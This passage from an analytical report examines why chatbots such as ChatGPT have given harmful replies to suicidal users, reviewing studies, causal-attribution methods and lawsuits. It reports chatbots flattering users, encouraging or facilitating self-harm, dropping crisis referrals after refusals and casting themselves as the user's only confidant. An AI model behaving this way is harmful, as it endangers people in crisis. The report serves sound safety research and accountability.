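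Some families dispute that there was any prior risk. Habib's parents say that police found no history of mental illness, family conflict or instability. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed their suit and two others against OpenAI. If OpenAI can't contradict the parents' account, an argument from prior risk would have little support in this case. But the lack of a known history can also mean that nobody noticed the risk. Sophie Rottenberg lived with supportive parents, including a father who is a psychologist and studies depression, and she was seeing a therapist. Neither her parents nor her therapist knew she was suicidal.

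Her mother believes she might have lived without ChatGPT, which is the opposite of OpenAI's argument about Adam Raine. Both claims are about what would have happened without ChatGPT, and a transcript can't show that.

### Why counting cases doesn't help

Some people will die soon after using ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to it, because so many people use it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to about 1.2 million people in 2025. NPR calculated 1.35 million from a more recent count of users. Suicidal people were at risk before they opened the app, and some would die in any week even if every reply were perfect.

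The estimate is uncertain, and OpenAI says it may change materially as its methods improve. It probably includes some false alarms, and it misses people who hide their intentions because it counts only explicit signs. The argument would hold even if the true number were half as large.

In a September 2025 interview quoted in the Raine complaint, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. If that rough guess is right, there are about 78,000 such deaths a year, and the few dozen that have reached courts or newspapers are a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

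If Altman's figure is right and ChatGPT raises these people's risk of suicide by 1 percent, it is responsible for about 15 of the 1,500 deaths each week, or nearly 800 a year. If it lowers their risk by 1 percent, it prevents about as many. The number of lawsuits could be the same in either case, since families sue over the conversations that went badly and rarely hear about the ones that helped. The number of lawsuits also depends on lawyers, so a rise would not by itself mean that ChatGPT had become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court has combined several of these cases into one California proceeding and that the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more.

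The same caution applies to timing. The Raines' lawyer J. Eli Wade-Scott told PolitiFact that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to before he died. That would probably be true of anyone who exchanged hundreds of messages a day with a chatbot, whatever caused the death. The messages ChatGPT sent him that night are much better evidence of its role.

Altman's numbers are also evidence against the claim that a suicidal user would have died anyway. The 1,500 deaths amount to about one for every 800 of the 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two figures don't describe exactly the same group, and someone with several recent attempts is in far more danger than average. But most people who tell ChatGPT that they are thinking about suicide evidently survive the week, so a history of suicidal thoughts alone can't make a death inevitable.

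Base rates also cannot show that any particular death was a coincidence. A hospital for the critically ill will lose many patients whom nobody could have saved, but one of its doctors may still have given a patient the wrong drug. An investigator would check that patient's chart, not the hospital's death rate. In a chatbot case, the investigator would read the conversation alongside evidence about the person's life.

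A reply that encourages suicide is a failure of the system that produced it, whatever an investigation concludes about the death. OpenAI judges replies this way in its own testing. It scored the updated GPT-5 as meeting its standards in 91 percent of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent for the previous version. It counted the other 9 percent as failures without asking whether they had hurt anyone. By that standard, ChatGPT's replies to Adam on his last night would still have been failures if he had lived.

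## Where the explanations part and what would test them

People who defend different explanations can agree that a chatbot's reply was a failure. They disagree about whether sycophancy caused it, how much each cause contributed when several combined, and what evidence would settle a real case.

### Whether sycophancy explains the replies

On the usual explanation, chatbots fail people in crisis because they flatter them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues examined both the flattery and the failures in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Using a language model to label the messages, the researchers found markers of sycophancy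 in more than 80 percent of those the chatbots wrote.

Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged their pain in 66.2 percent of these cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent, or about seven cases. That rate is alarming, but if sycophancy alone determined the replies, chatbots this agreeable should have encouraged or facilitated self-harm far more often. Something else, probably safety training, restrained them. Flattery was also so common in these logs that it can't by itself explain why only some replies went wrong.

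The 80 percent figure is also a rough measure. It includes replies that merely restate what the user said, which a good therapist also does. In a chart in the same paper that averages across participants, the share is more than 70 percent. Human raters rejected about a third of the software's labels in a sample they checked.

A second study, *DelusionEval* (2026), used logs from 18 users in the same collection. Moore, Mock and colleagues gave 589 excerpts from these conversations to other models and scored what each wrote next. The table shows results for five of the models. The sycophancy scores come from different conversations than the self-harm scores.

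| Model | Replies with sycophancy markers | Replies discouraging self-harm | Replies facilitating self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 21% | 16.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 25.4% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4 were about equally sycophantic, but GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm four times as often. The least sycophantic model hardly ever discouraged it. Discouragement scores near 100 percent shouldn't be expected, because the researchers scored every reply in a stretch of conversation, including those that didn't call for a warning. Facilitating self-harm seems to follow sycophancy more closely than discouraging it does, though 3 percent is only about six replies. Grok 4.20 facilitated self-harm most often, at 7 percent, yet it also discouraged self-harm more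 often than GPT-4o did.

The two habits also changed differently as conversations got longer. For every 100 earlier messages the researchers added, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm to self or others about 4 percentage points less often, with no clear change in sycophancy.

Simulated conversations give the usual explanation more support. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model scored the chatbots on 13 mental health risks. A single underlying dimension accounted for 62.4 percent of the variation in these scores. Sycophancy, reinforcing harmful beliefs and helping with risky actions all rose along it.

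Some of this pattern may come from the simulated users, who had instructions to draw out failures. When a user keeps asking for approval of something harmful, agreeing is nearly the same as failing. One judge also gave all 13 scores, so a negative overall judgment of a conversation may have affected several of them. On this evidence, sycophancy explains replies that encourage self-harm better than it explains replies that never mention help.

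### When a user turns down help

Sycophancy could still explain some of the missing help if chatbots suggest help and then drop the suggestion when users object, as GPT-4o did when Alice Carrier objected to a crisis line. An October 2026 study by Nepal, Heo and colleagues, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, comes close to testing this. In each of 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The user then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you," before changing the subject to medieval history.

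The 17 chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7 percent of their first replies, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94. Eight of the chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. One of these eight, Claude Opus 5, answered a refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." GPT-4o had also told Michael Lines "I'm not going anywhere" on the day of his suicide attempt, although Opus 5 also asked about the user's safety.

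Ceasing to urge outside help is not clearly worse than repeating the advice. Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply during the refusals and brought up outside help again in 76 percent of conversations after the change of subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its advice almost every time but asked about safety in only 2 percent of its replies during the refusals. Suicide prevention training recommends finding out what keeps the person from seeking help, but only 2 percent of the replies that urged outside help asked about this.

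The study also lacks a comparison needed to prove capitulation. The user always refused, so nobody knows how often these chatbots would have repeated their advice after a neutral remark. A chatbot may drop a suggestion because it has already made it. Huang and Cai included neutral remarks in their moral puzzles for this reason, and the same control would be easy to add here.

The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17). This link may help explain ChatGPT's offer to be Adam Raine's confidant, which was hard to explain as agreement with what he had just written. A chatbot that accepts "you're the only one I can actually talk to" agrees with the user and takes on the role of confidant in the same reply.

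In all five product lines where the researchers tested two versions, the newer one gave up sooner. They say their data can't show why. They used no system prompt or memory, so the differences must come from the models and their default settings, but any stage of training could be the cause.

### Which causes fit which replies

Each of the five kinds of failing reply has more than one plausible cause, and telling those causes apart would take a different observation for each kind.

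| Failing reply | Causes that could produce it | What would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Validating despair | Training that rewarded or demonstrated agreement; an instruction to match the user's tone; earlier replies that had already agreed | Whether the same message gets the same answer in a fresh chat, and from copies of the model saved before preference training |
| Discouraging disclosure | A companion role built up over a long conversation; a reward for intimacy or continued use | Whether the reply disappears when the earlier companion-like replies do |
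| Supplying information | Training to follow requests; gaps in refusal training; circumvention | Whether the model still answers without the user's misleading reason |
| Playing a role that welcomes death | A persona from the user or app maker; drift away from the assistant character; fiction in the pretraining text | Who introduced the role, and whether the reply survives without it |
| Failing to offer help, or falsely promising it | Capitulation; lost or shortened history; missing safeguards; invented facts about the product | Whether a neutral remark in place of the user's objection brings the advice back, and whether accurate product information in the system prompt removes the promise |

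Preference training could contribute to what every row describes, but the evidence about raters' preference for agreement applies fairly directly only to validating despair. Some of the other causes are product decisions. A rerun can show that a missing safeguard mattered, but internal documents are needed to show why the company left it out.

In chat logs, Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. A company that rewarded long conversations could therefore end up rewarding expressions of romantic interest. But the correlation may also arise because users who are already deeply attached both send such messages and keep talking.

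### Dividing the blame

Lawyers and journalists often want to know how much of the blame belongs to each cause. In an invented example, a company sends the same 1,000 messages from people in crisis to four versions of its chatbot and counts the failing replies.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Without preference training | 10 | 15 |
| With preference training | 20 | 60 |

The public version has both preference training and memory, and it fails 60 times. Without preference training it would fail 15 times, so removing the training prevents 45 failures, or 75 percent. Without memory it would fail 20 times, so removing memory prevents 40, or 67 percent. Ten failures happen with neither cause present. Of the other 50, training alone produces 10, memory alone produces 5, and 35 occur only when both are present. Removing either cause prevents all 35. Both percentages are therefore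 correct, but they add up to 142 because those failures are counted twice.

The 75 percent is the reduction in failures the company would get by removing preference training and leaving memory on. If training never prevents a failure, it is also the chance that a particular failing reply would not have occurred without the training. Real preference training also teaches refusals, so it probably prevents some failures while causing others, and 75 percent would then be a minimum for that chance. Because both percentages are above 50, a court could find that each cause was more likely than not a but-for cause of the reply.

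Someone who needs shares that add up to 100 percent can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the causes one at a time, in every order, and averages what each one contributes. Training adds 10 failures if it comes first (from 10 to 20) and 45 if it comes second (from 15 to 60), for an average of 27.5. Memory adds 5 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, for an average of 22.5. The two averages add up to the full increase of 50 failures, from 10 to 60.

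If one company had trained the model and another had added the memory feature, the Shapley value would be a reasonable way to split the damages between them, 55 to 45. But it doesn't predict the result of any repair, since no change to this chatbot would prevent exactly 27.5 failures. That figure comes from dividing the 35 joint failures equally, which is a convention about fairness.

The shares also depend on how finely one divides the causes. Suppose memory in the invented example consists of a profile and an instruction to personalise the answer, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment, and has no effect unless both are present. Counting these two parts separately gives three causes instead of two and lowers training's share from 27.5 to about 21.7, so a lawyer for the company that trained the model would have good reason to argue for it, even though the chatbot behaves exactly as before.

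Causes can also substitute for each other, in which case removing them one at a time understates their effects. If training alone, memory alone and both together each produced 60 failures, removing either one would prevent none of them, and a careless investigator would wrongly rule out both. *PersonaForge* (2026), a study of simulated users, found a similar pattern when it removed parts of the prompts describing the users' characters. The remaining parts partly made up for any one that was missing, but the simulation got much worse when most of them were gone.

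The chatbot and the user's condition also interact in tests of mental health conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved much like the other chatbots when the simulated user had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far worse when the user was manic, so no single percentage can divide the harm between the two. A search found no study that used messages about suicide to fill in all four cells of a table like the invented one. Such a study would need a copy of the model from before preference training, as in the checkpoint studies, and a memory feature that works with it.

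### Replaying a conversation

For a single reply, the most informative experiment would be a replay test. An investigator with full access could run one as follows:

1. Choose the reply and write down what would count as a failure before running anything. The people who score the results shouldn't know which version produced them.
2. Restore everything the model received: the exact model version, the system prompt, any custom instructions, the remembered text, and the conversation as the company's software had shortened it. Also restore the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words.
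3. Run the unchanged conversation many times. Suppose the failing reply appears 6 percent of the time. Ten runs would miss it completely more than half the time, while 1,000 runs would produce about 60 examples.
4. Change one thing, such as the memory, and repeat the same number of runs. If failures fall from about 60 to about 20, memory contributed to the reply.
5. Change the components in pairs as well, to find effects that depend on more than one of them.

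In the second step, investigators need to handle even the saved chat carefully. Moore and colleagues explain that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch wherever the user edited a message or asked for another reply. An investigator who replayed the wrong branch would be testing a conversation that never took place. The file can also contain hidden messages that the user never saw but that may have influenced the answer.

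In the fourth step, replacing a memory is better than deleting it, because deleting it also shortens the input. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a study of which news outlets AI agents cite, shows how to do this. The researchers gave six models an irrelevant memory about a houseplant, which had no detectable effect, while memories about the user's politics or distrust of the media did change the citations. A replay about self-harm could similarly replace "I'm a burden to everyone" with a remembered fact about gardening.

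Moore, Mock and colleagues have published the closest thing to such a test that uses conversations of people who came to harm. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, recorded its reply, and then returned to the original transcript for the next message. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when they reran it, sycophancy markers appeared in 35.5 percent of its replies, compared with 62.2 percent in the original transcripts. It facilitated harm to self or others in 6.7 percent, compared with 11.7 percent.

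Part of that drop was bound to happen because the researchers had picked stretches of conversation that showed the behaviours they wanted to study. If a chatbot fails 6 percent of the time and someone collects only the failures, rerunning those messages will produce failures only about 6 percent of the time. A reply in a lawsuit is selected in the same way, so a company couldn't clear its chatbot by rerunning the conversation once and getting a good answer. The researchers suggest that missing system prompts, missing memory or a different version of GPT-4o may also account for some of the drop. Their experiment can't separate these possibilities from the effect of selection.

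They also tested conversation length directly. With up to 20 messages of history, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of its replies. When they added the 350 messages that had come before, the rate rose to 41.1 percent. The longer test could only include conversations with that much earlier text, so the two rates may come from slightly different sets of conversations. Each model answered each message only once, which is enough to estimate average rates but not to explain any particular reply.

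Researchers could learn more from replaying the March 27 exchange, in which ChatGPT asked Adam Raine not to leave in view something he wanted someone to find. If the cause was a companion role built up over months, replacing ChatGPT's earlier intimate replies with neutral ones should make the request much rarer. If training had taught the model to keep users talking to it, the request should still appear in a short conversation, but less often in a copy of the model without that training. Both changes might make the request rarer, which would suggest that the two causes interact.

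### What the user would have written next

A replay keeps the user's messages the same, but a person who had received better replies in March would have written different messages in April. Rerunning an April exchange therefore shows why the chatbot gave that reply after that history, but not whether the conversation would have reached the same point if the chatbot had answered differently in March.

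Simulated users let researchers change a chatbot's reply and see how the conversation continues. In each of 482 simulated conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, then had the same chatbot and simulated user continue from both versions. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later. One bad reply can evidently make later ones worse, so a safeguard that catches it early may prevent more than one failure.

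In a separate test, they rewrote the user message that came just before the concerning reply to make it calmer, and the chatbot's answer improved much more consistently. They had also regenerated the answer to the original message, so a second try alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the improvement partly reflects an easier task, since a calmer message gives a chatbot less opportunity to fail. It also doesn't show that the user was to blame for the original answer.

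*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a privacy study, tested how a chatbot's memory affects what the user writes next. It regenerated the chatbot's replies without the remembered text, then had a simulated user respond three times to each version. In a self-harm case, the same design could show whether memory leads the user to write more despairing messages and whether it leads the chatbot to answer them badly.

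A simulated user is still a language model, with its own tendencies to agree and to prolong a conversation. Weilnhammer's team asked 27 clinicians to judge its simulated exchanges, and the clinicians rated most of them plausible or genuine. This suggests that the simulated users write much as people in crisis generally do. For Adam Raine's case, though, the simulation would have to predict whether a better answer on March 27 would have led him to leave the sign for his family to find, and even a realistic simulated teenager might choose differently from him.

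## Why public accounts rarely separate the causes

To replay a ChatGPT conversation faithfully, an investigator needs the exact model and everything it received, and only OpenAI has both. Everyone else depends on court complaints, company statements, news reports and incident databases. These sources often repeat one another, and none was written to find out which part of a chatbot produced a reply.

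### Complaints and company statements

Most of the quoted messages the public has seen come from legal complaints. Lawyers write these to win a case, so they choose the worst replies and list every claim that might succeed. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes the claims in three suits filed in October 2026, including one by Mathias Habib's parents. The claims include negligence, product liability, wrongful death, invasion of privacy, manslaughter and deliberately encouraging suicide. A lawyer could prove any of these without showing whether a reply came from preference training, fine-tuning or memory.

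It makes sense for plaintiffs to allege every plausible cause at the start. They haven't seen the company's records, and they could lose if they blamed only the reward model and the records later pointed to the system prompt. The list of causes in a complaint therefore reflects legal caution more than evidence.

OpenAI's fullest public explanation of a failure, its post-mortem on the April 2025 update, doesn't discuss any death, and its comments on individual deaths are brief. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports OpenAI's response to the case of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose after asking ChatGPT about combining drugs. A spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking, said the conversations took place on a version that is no longer available, and described ChatGPT's current safeguards, none of which explains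 why the older version answered as it did.

OpenAI also has reason to fear that plaintiffs will use its admissions against it. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026), Alice Carrier's mother argues that the sycophancy OpenAI admitted to in April 2025 was present throughout the months her daughter used ChatGPT. In a September 2026 court filing, described in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), Florida's attorney general cited comments by Altman and other technology leaders about the speed of AI development as an admission that OpenAI doesn't fully know how its service works. Given these filings, a company lawyer would probably advise against publishing a post-mortem on a death.

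### What happens to a case in the news

News reports usually shorten the complaint, and the details that would help separate the causes are often cut first. The IBTimes UK article says that Carrier told ChatGPT 41 times that she wanted to die and that the system "not once" tried to save her. Her mother's complaint, however, acknowledges that ChatGPT gave good advice in 2024 and provided a crisis number in Carrier's last days. Someone who read only the article wouldn't know that the replies had changed over time, and that change is the main reason the case is useful for studying causes.

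The same article, from June 2026, says that OpenAI "plans to add parental controls", but the company had already introduced them in September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The line seems to be left over from earlier coverage.

Some reports reproduce one side's account almost unchanged. IT-Online opens its article with the same sentence as the press release from Tech Justice Law, the group that filed the three suits. It then states as fact that ChatGPT led Habib "unprompted" into philosophical conversations. That word matters because it would rule out his having steered the conversation himself. His parents' account in the Lebanese press is less clear-cut, since they say he began by asking ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult.

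Reports also tend to leave out the model version, the system prompt and whether memory was on. When they do name a model, the name can be wrong. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes a judge's ruling that refers to "GPT-o4". OpenAI has had models called GPT-4o and o4-mini, but no GPT-o4. The judge probably meant GPT-4o, since the families' other suits concern that model, but someone compiling cases by model could easily list this one under the wrong model.

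Repetition can make a single allegation look like several. The claim that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week appears in the Raine complaint, the November 2025 suits, Carrier's suit and Florida's. Employees had described the rushed launch to reporters in 2024, so the claim has some independent support. But repeating it in another complaint adds no support unless the lawyers have found new documents or witnesses.

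### Counting incidents

Incident databases collect these reports, and people use them to judge whether a problem is growing. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works for self-harm in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They searched two public databases for 2024 and 2025 to find out how many conversations involved a chatbot encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it, when an American user sought support about it.

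| Database | Matching entries, 2024 | Matching entries, 2025 | What the 2025 entries contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | Six individual cases, three safety tests, three composite narratives |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | 8 | 77 | Three individual cases, after removing duplicates and composite narratives |

Without duplicates and composite narratives, the OECD database's apparent rise from 8 to 77 entries was a rise from one case to three. A composite narrative is an entry about a general problem, such as a professional association's warning about chatbots. By mid-November 2025, lawyers had sued OpenAI over five deaths, so the database was also missing cases that were in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) names the five who died as Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking, a 17-year-old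 called Lacey and a 48-year-old called Ceccanti.

Researchers had a language model estimate how many instances of harm each entry in the AI Incident Database described. The estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two composite narratives accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, so people in distress were counted as chatbot failures. Companies may publish fewer such estimates if doing so inflates their incident totals.

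Because the databases were so thin, Mengesha and colleagues also made their own estimate. They multiplied the number of weekly American chatbot users by OpenAI's 0.15 percent, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They assumed that ChatGPT gave an undesired response in 60 percent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that. They applied the same rates to every other chatbot. The result was about 2.4 million conversations with an undesired response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

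By this estimate, failures rose by about two thirds while the failure rate fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating", meaning chatbots are becoming safer per conversation while more people are exposed to them. They gave this pattern a probability of 58.6 percent and gave a probability of 31.6 percent to the data being too uncertain to classify.

The 4 million figure is probably much too high. The failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on conversations it chose because they were difficult, and ordinary conversations should go wrong less often. The falling rate restates OpenAI's finding that its newer models did better, so it isn't independent evidence. The researchers show that the number of incidents can rise even as the failure rate falls. But even a perfect count would only show how often chatbots fail, and an investigator would still have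 to work out why.

### What outsiders cannot rerun

The name "GPT-4o" doesn't identify which version of the model someone used. OpenAI used the name in ChatGPT from May 2024 to February 2026 and changed the model several times during that period. The version Adam Raine used in December 2024 may have differed from the one he used in March 2025, and neither he nor his parents could have told from the screen.

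Companies also test new versions on some users, as OpenAI did with several candidates before the April 2025 update. Suppose a company gives a trial version to 5 percent of users, and it fails four times as often as the standard one. About one in six failing replies would then come from the trial version. An outsider who tried to explain those replies by studying the standard version would have the wrong model, and would probably conclude that the user had done something unusual.

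Even outsiders who test the right version of a chatbot lack the information to connect its replies to its training. For example, OpenAI hasn't published the reward signals it used for GPT-4o or how heavily it weighted them. A journalist who types a message from a lawsuit into ChatGPT and gets a sensible answer learns very little, because they ran the test only once and without the user's history.

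The causes also become harder to separate as time passes and models are retired. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on January 29, 2026, which left the public about two weeks to test the product named in most of the lawsuits. Moore, Mock and colleagues were still able to rerun a version of GPT-4o for *DelusionEval*, but without ChatGPT's system prompt and memory.

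A company can retire a model without deleting it. If OpenAI has kept the old versions and records of which users received them, it could still replay conversations on the versions that produced them, or a court could order it to let an expert do so.

### What courts need to decide

Lawsuits are the most likely way for such records to become public, because a court can force a company to hand over documents. But plaintiffs may be able to win without them. In a design-defect claim, they argue that the product's design made it unreasonably dangerous. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the California plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of "sycophantic design", and calls this a specific architectural critique, though it is specific only about the behaviour, not its cause. A jury could find that ChatGPT was too agreeable and that OpenAI could have made it safer, without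 hearing which stage of training was responsible.

The plaintiffs in the Nelson case cite a California law that stops AI companies from defending themselves by saying that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously. In their complaint, quoted by CNA, they write that OpenAI is liable "no matter how clever, independent, willful, spiteful" its product may be. This is a sensible rule for deciding who pays, but it means that OpenAI gains little in court by explaining how an unexpected habit arose in training, unless the explanation helps it on some other point.

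The states' consumer-protection claims depend even less on the technical cause, because they mostly concern what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety. If a company advertised a product as safe for teenagers when it knew otherwise, the advertisement was misleading whichever part of the system was at fault.

Evidence about causes also tends to come late in a case. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, the parties will probably argue first over whether the law shields the company. Two common defences are Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what others post on them, and the First Amendment's protection of speech. The parties get to the ordinary questions of duty, injury and causation only if the claims survive.

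OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT isn't a product. In the California cases, the company has called it a "software based service", according to National Law Review. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) describes a similar argument in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. If a judge accepted this argument, the product liability claims could fail before anyone examined how OpenAI trained the model.

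Cases can also end early. Garcia v. Character Technologies, the suit over the death of the 14-year-old Character.AI user, got further than most. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims go ahead. National Law Review says the court treated the chatbot as a product for these claims, while Mondaq says the question stayed open. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits, so the family no longer had to prove its case and the company no longer had to produce evidence about its model. The public still doesn't know which model wrote the chatbot's replies.

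Even when a case continues, much of the evidence may stay private, because protective orders let the parties use confidential documents without publishing them. There are good reasons to keep some of Adam Raine's chats under seal, since they contain a teenager's private thoughts and details about his relatives, and parts could endanger readers. But sealing them also prevents outsiders from checking whether each side has quoted him fairly.

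### The litigation in December 2026

A search found no trial date or ruling on the merits in the self-harm cases, and no internal OpenAI document released through them. So far the courts have mainly decided where the cases should be heard.

| Proceeding | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| Coordinated California cases (San Francisco) | Court coordinated 12 cases in February 2026; at least 18 related cases by June |
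| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI (federal court, San Francisco) | Judge let it continue alongside a related state case in April 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Returned to state court in September 2026; state then asked for a temporary injunction |
| Suits by eight other states | Filed separately on October 14, 2026 |

The lawyers in the California cases asked for coordination in November 2025, and the court held a hearing on January 30, 2026. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, which should make it easier to exchange documents once for all of them. Mondaq notes that it doesn't address whether any of the claims are true. Four of the first eight suits accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. It may be hard to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, and internal documents on what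 the company knew would matter more for these claims than for an ordinary product claim.

The Soelberg ruling comes closest to discussing causes. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in state court. OpenAI argued that the federal suit should not proceed alongside the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed, because whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death "is not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused the son's suicide. But he was distinguishing between two outcomes and did not need to ask why the model wrote the replies.

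Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Its 83-page complaint alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and names Altman personally. OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, and eight days later Florida asked for it to be returned to state court. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge granted the request in September.

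Two weeks later the attorney general asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from letting it solicit engagement by prolonging conversations. To meet the second demand, OpenAI would have to change the chatbot's behaviour, but no one would first have to establish whether that behaviour comes from a reward signal or an instruction. The injunction would also bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, which goes far beyond self-harm. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a later review of Florida's cases, mentions the request but no decision on it.

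In October, the attorneys general of eight other states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Some reports describe these suits as a single lawsuit. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and they also consider it a public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). OpenAI responded that no system is perfect, and that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them.

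Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the complaints in the eight courts refer to the wrongful-death suits that families had already filed. The complaints therefore don't start from eight separate investigations, though each court could still produce its own evidence. They also cover cybersecurity incidents and the collection of children's data, so they combine even more issues than the private suits do.

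According to Tom's Hardware, Florida's case relies partly on a diary by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and on a former board member's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying", both of which became public at the Musk v. Altman trial in May 2026. This evidence could help show how the company's leaders made decisions, but GPT-4o's training records would be more useful for explaining its replies.

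### What an adequate report would contain

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (August 2025), by three former federal officials, lists questions for AI companies. They include whether a company has checked if its training data rewards agreement, compared short conversations with long ones that use memory, and tested sycophantic versions of its chatbot on users to see the effect on growth. Honest answers would help explain why a chatbot tends to flatter.

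Answers to these questions wouldn't explain a particular reply, because the questions are about a company's general conduct. An adequate incident report would need information about both the reply and the company's conduct. The table shows what such a report could contain and how much of it Georgetown's list already covers.

| Contents of the report | What they would help decide | Covered by Georgetown's list |
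|---|---|---|
| The model version behind each reply, including trial versions | Whether an update changed the replies | Partly: how the company approves updates |
| The system prompt, remembered text and conversation history the model received | Whether settings drew out the reply | Partly: the general effects of memory and length |
| The full log, with classifier scores and what the company did about them | Whether the user steered or circumvented, and whether a safeguard failed | Partly: audits of conversations about self-harm |
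| Reward signals and example replies used in training | Which stage taught the habit | Partly: whether training rewarded agreement |
| Test results, and who approved the release despite them | Whether a product decision let the problem through | Yes |
| Reruns with one component changed, and the failure rate of each version | Which components contributed to the reply | No: only experiments on conversations in general |
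| Evidence about the person's health and circumstances | Whether the reply contributed to the harm | No |

The whole report couldn't be public, because families may not want strangers to read the log, and a full account of how someone got past a safeguard could help others do the same. Industries such as aviation and healthcare have systems for reporting accidents, which Mengesha and colleagues credit with improving safety. A similar body for chatbots could examine the log in private and publish its conclusions, including the failure rates from the reruns. This would also help companies that are wrongly blamed. If OpenAI is right that the Raine complaint misrepresents Adam's chats, an independent report would be more convincing than a statement from its lawyers.

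### What companies have to disclose

No current law requires a report like this. The EU AI Act has rules on reporting serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues explain that the reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. The Act's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to a few large developers. They cover catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system, but not a chatbot encouraging one person's suicide.

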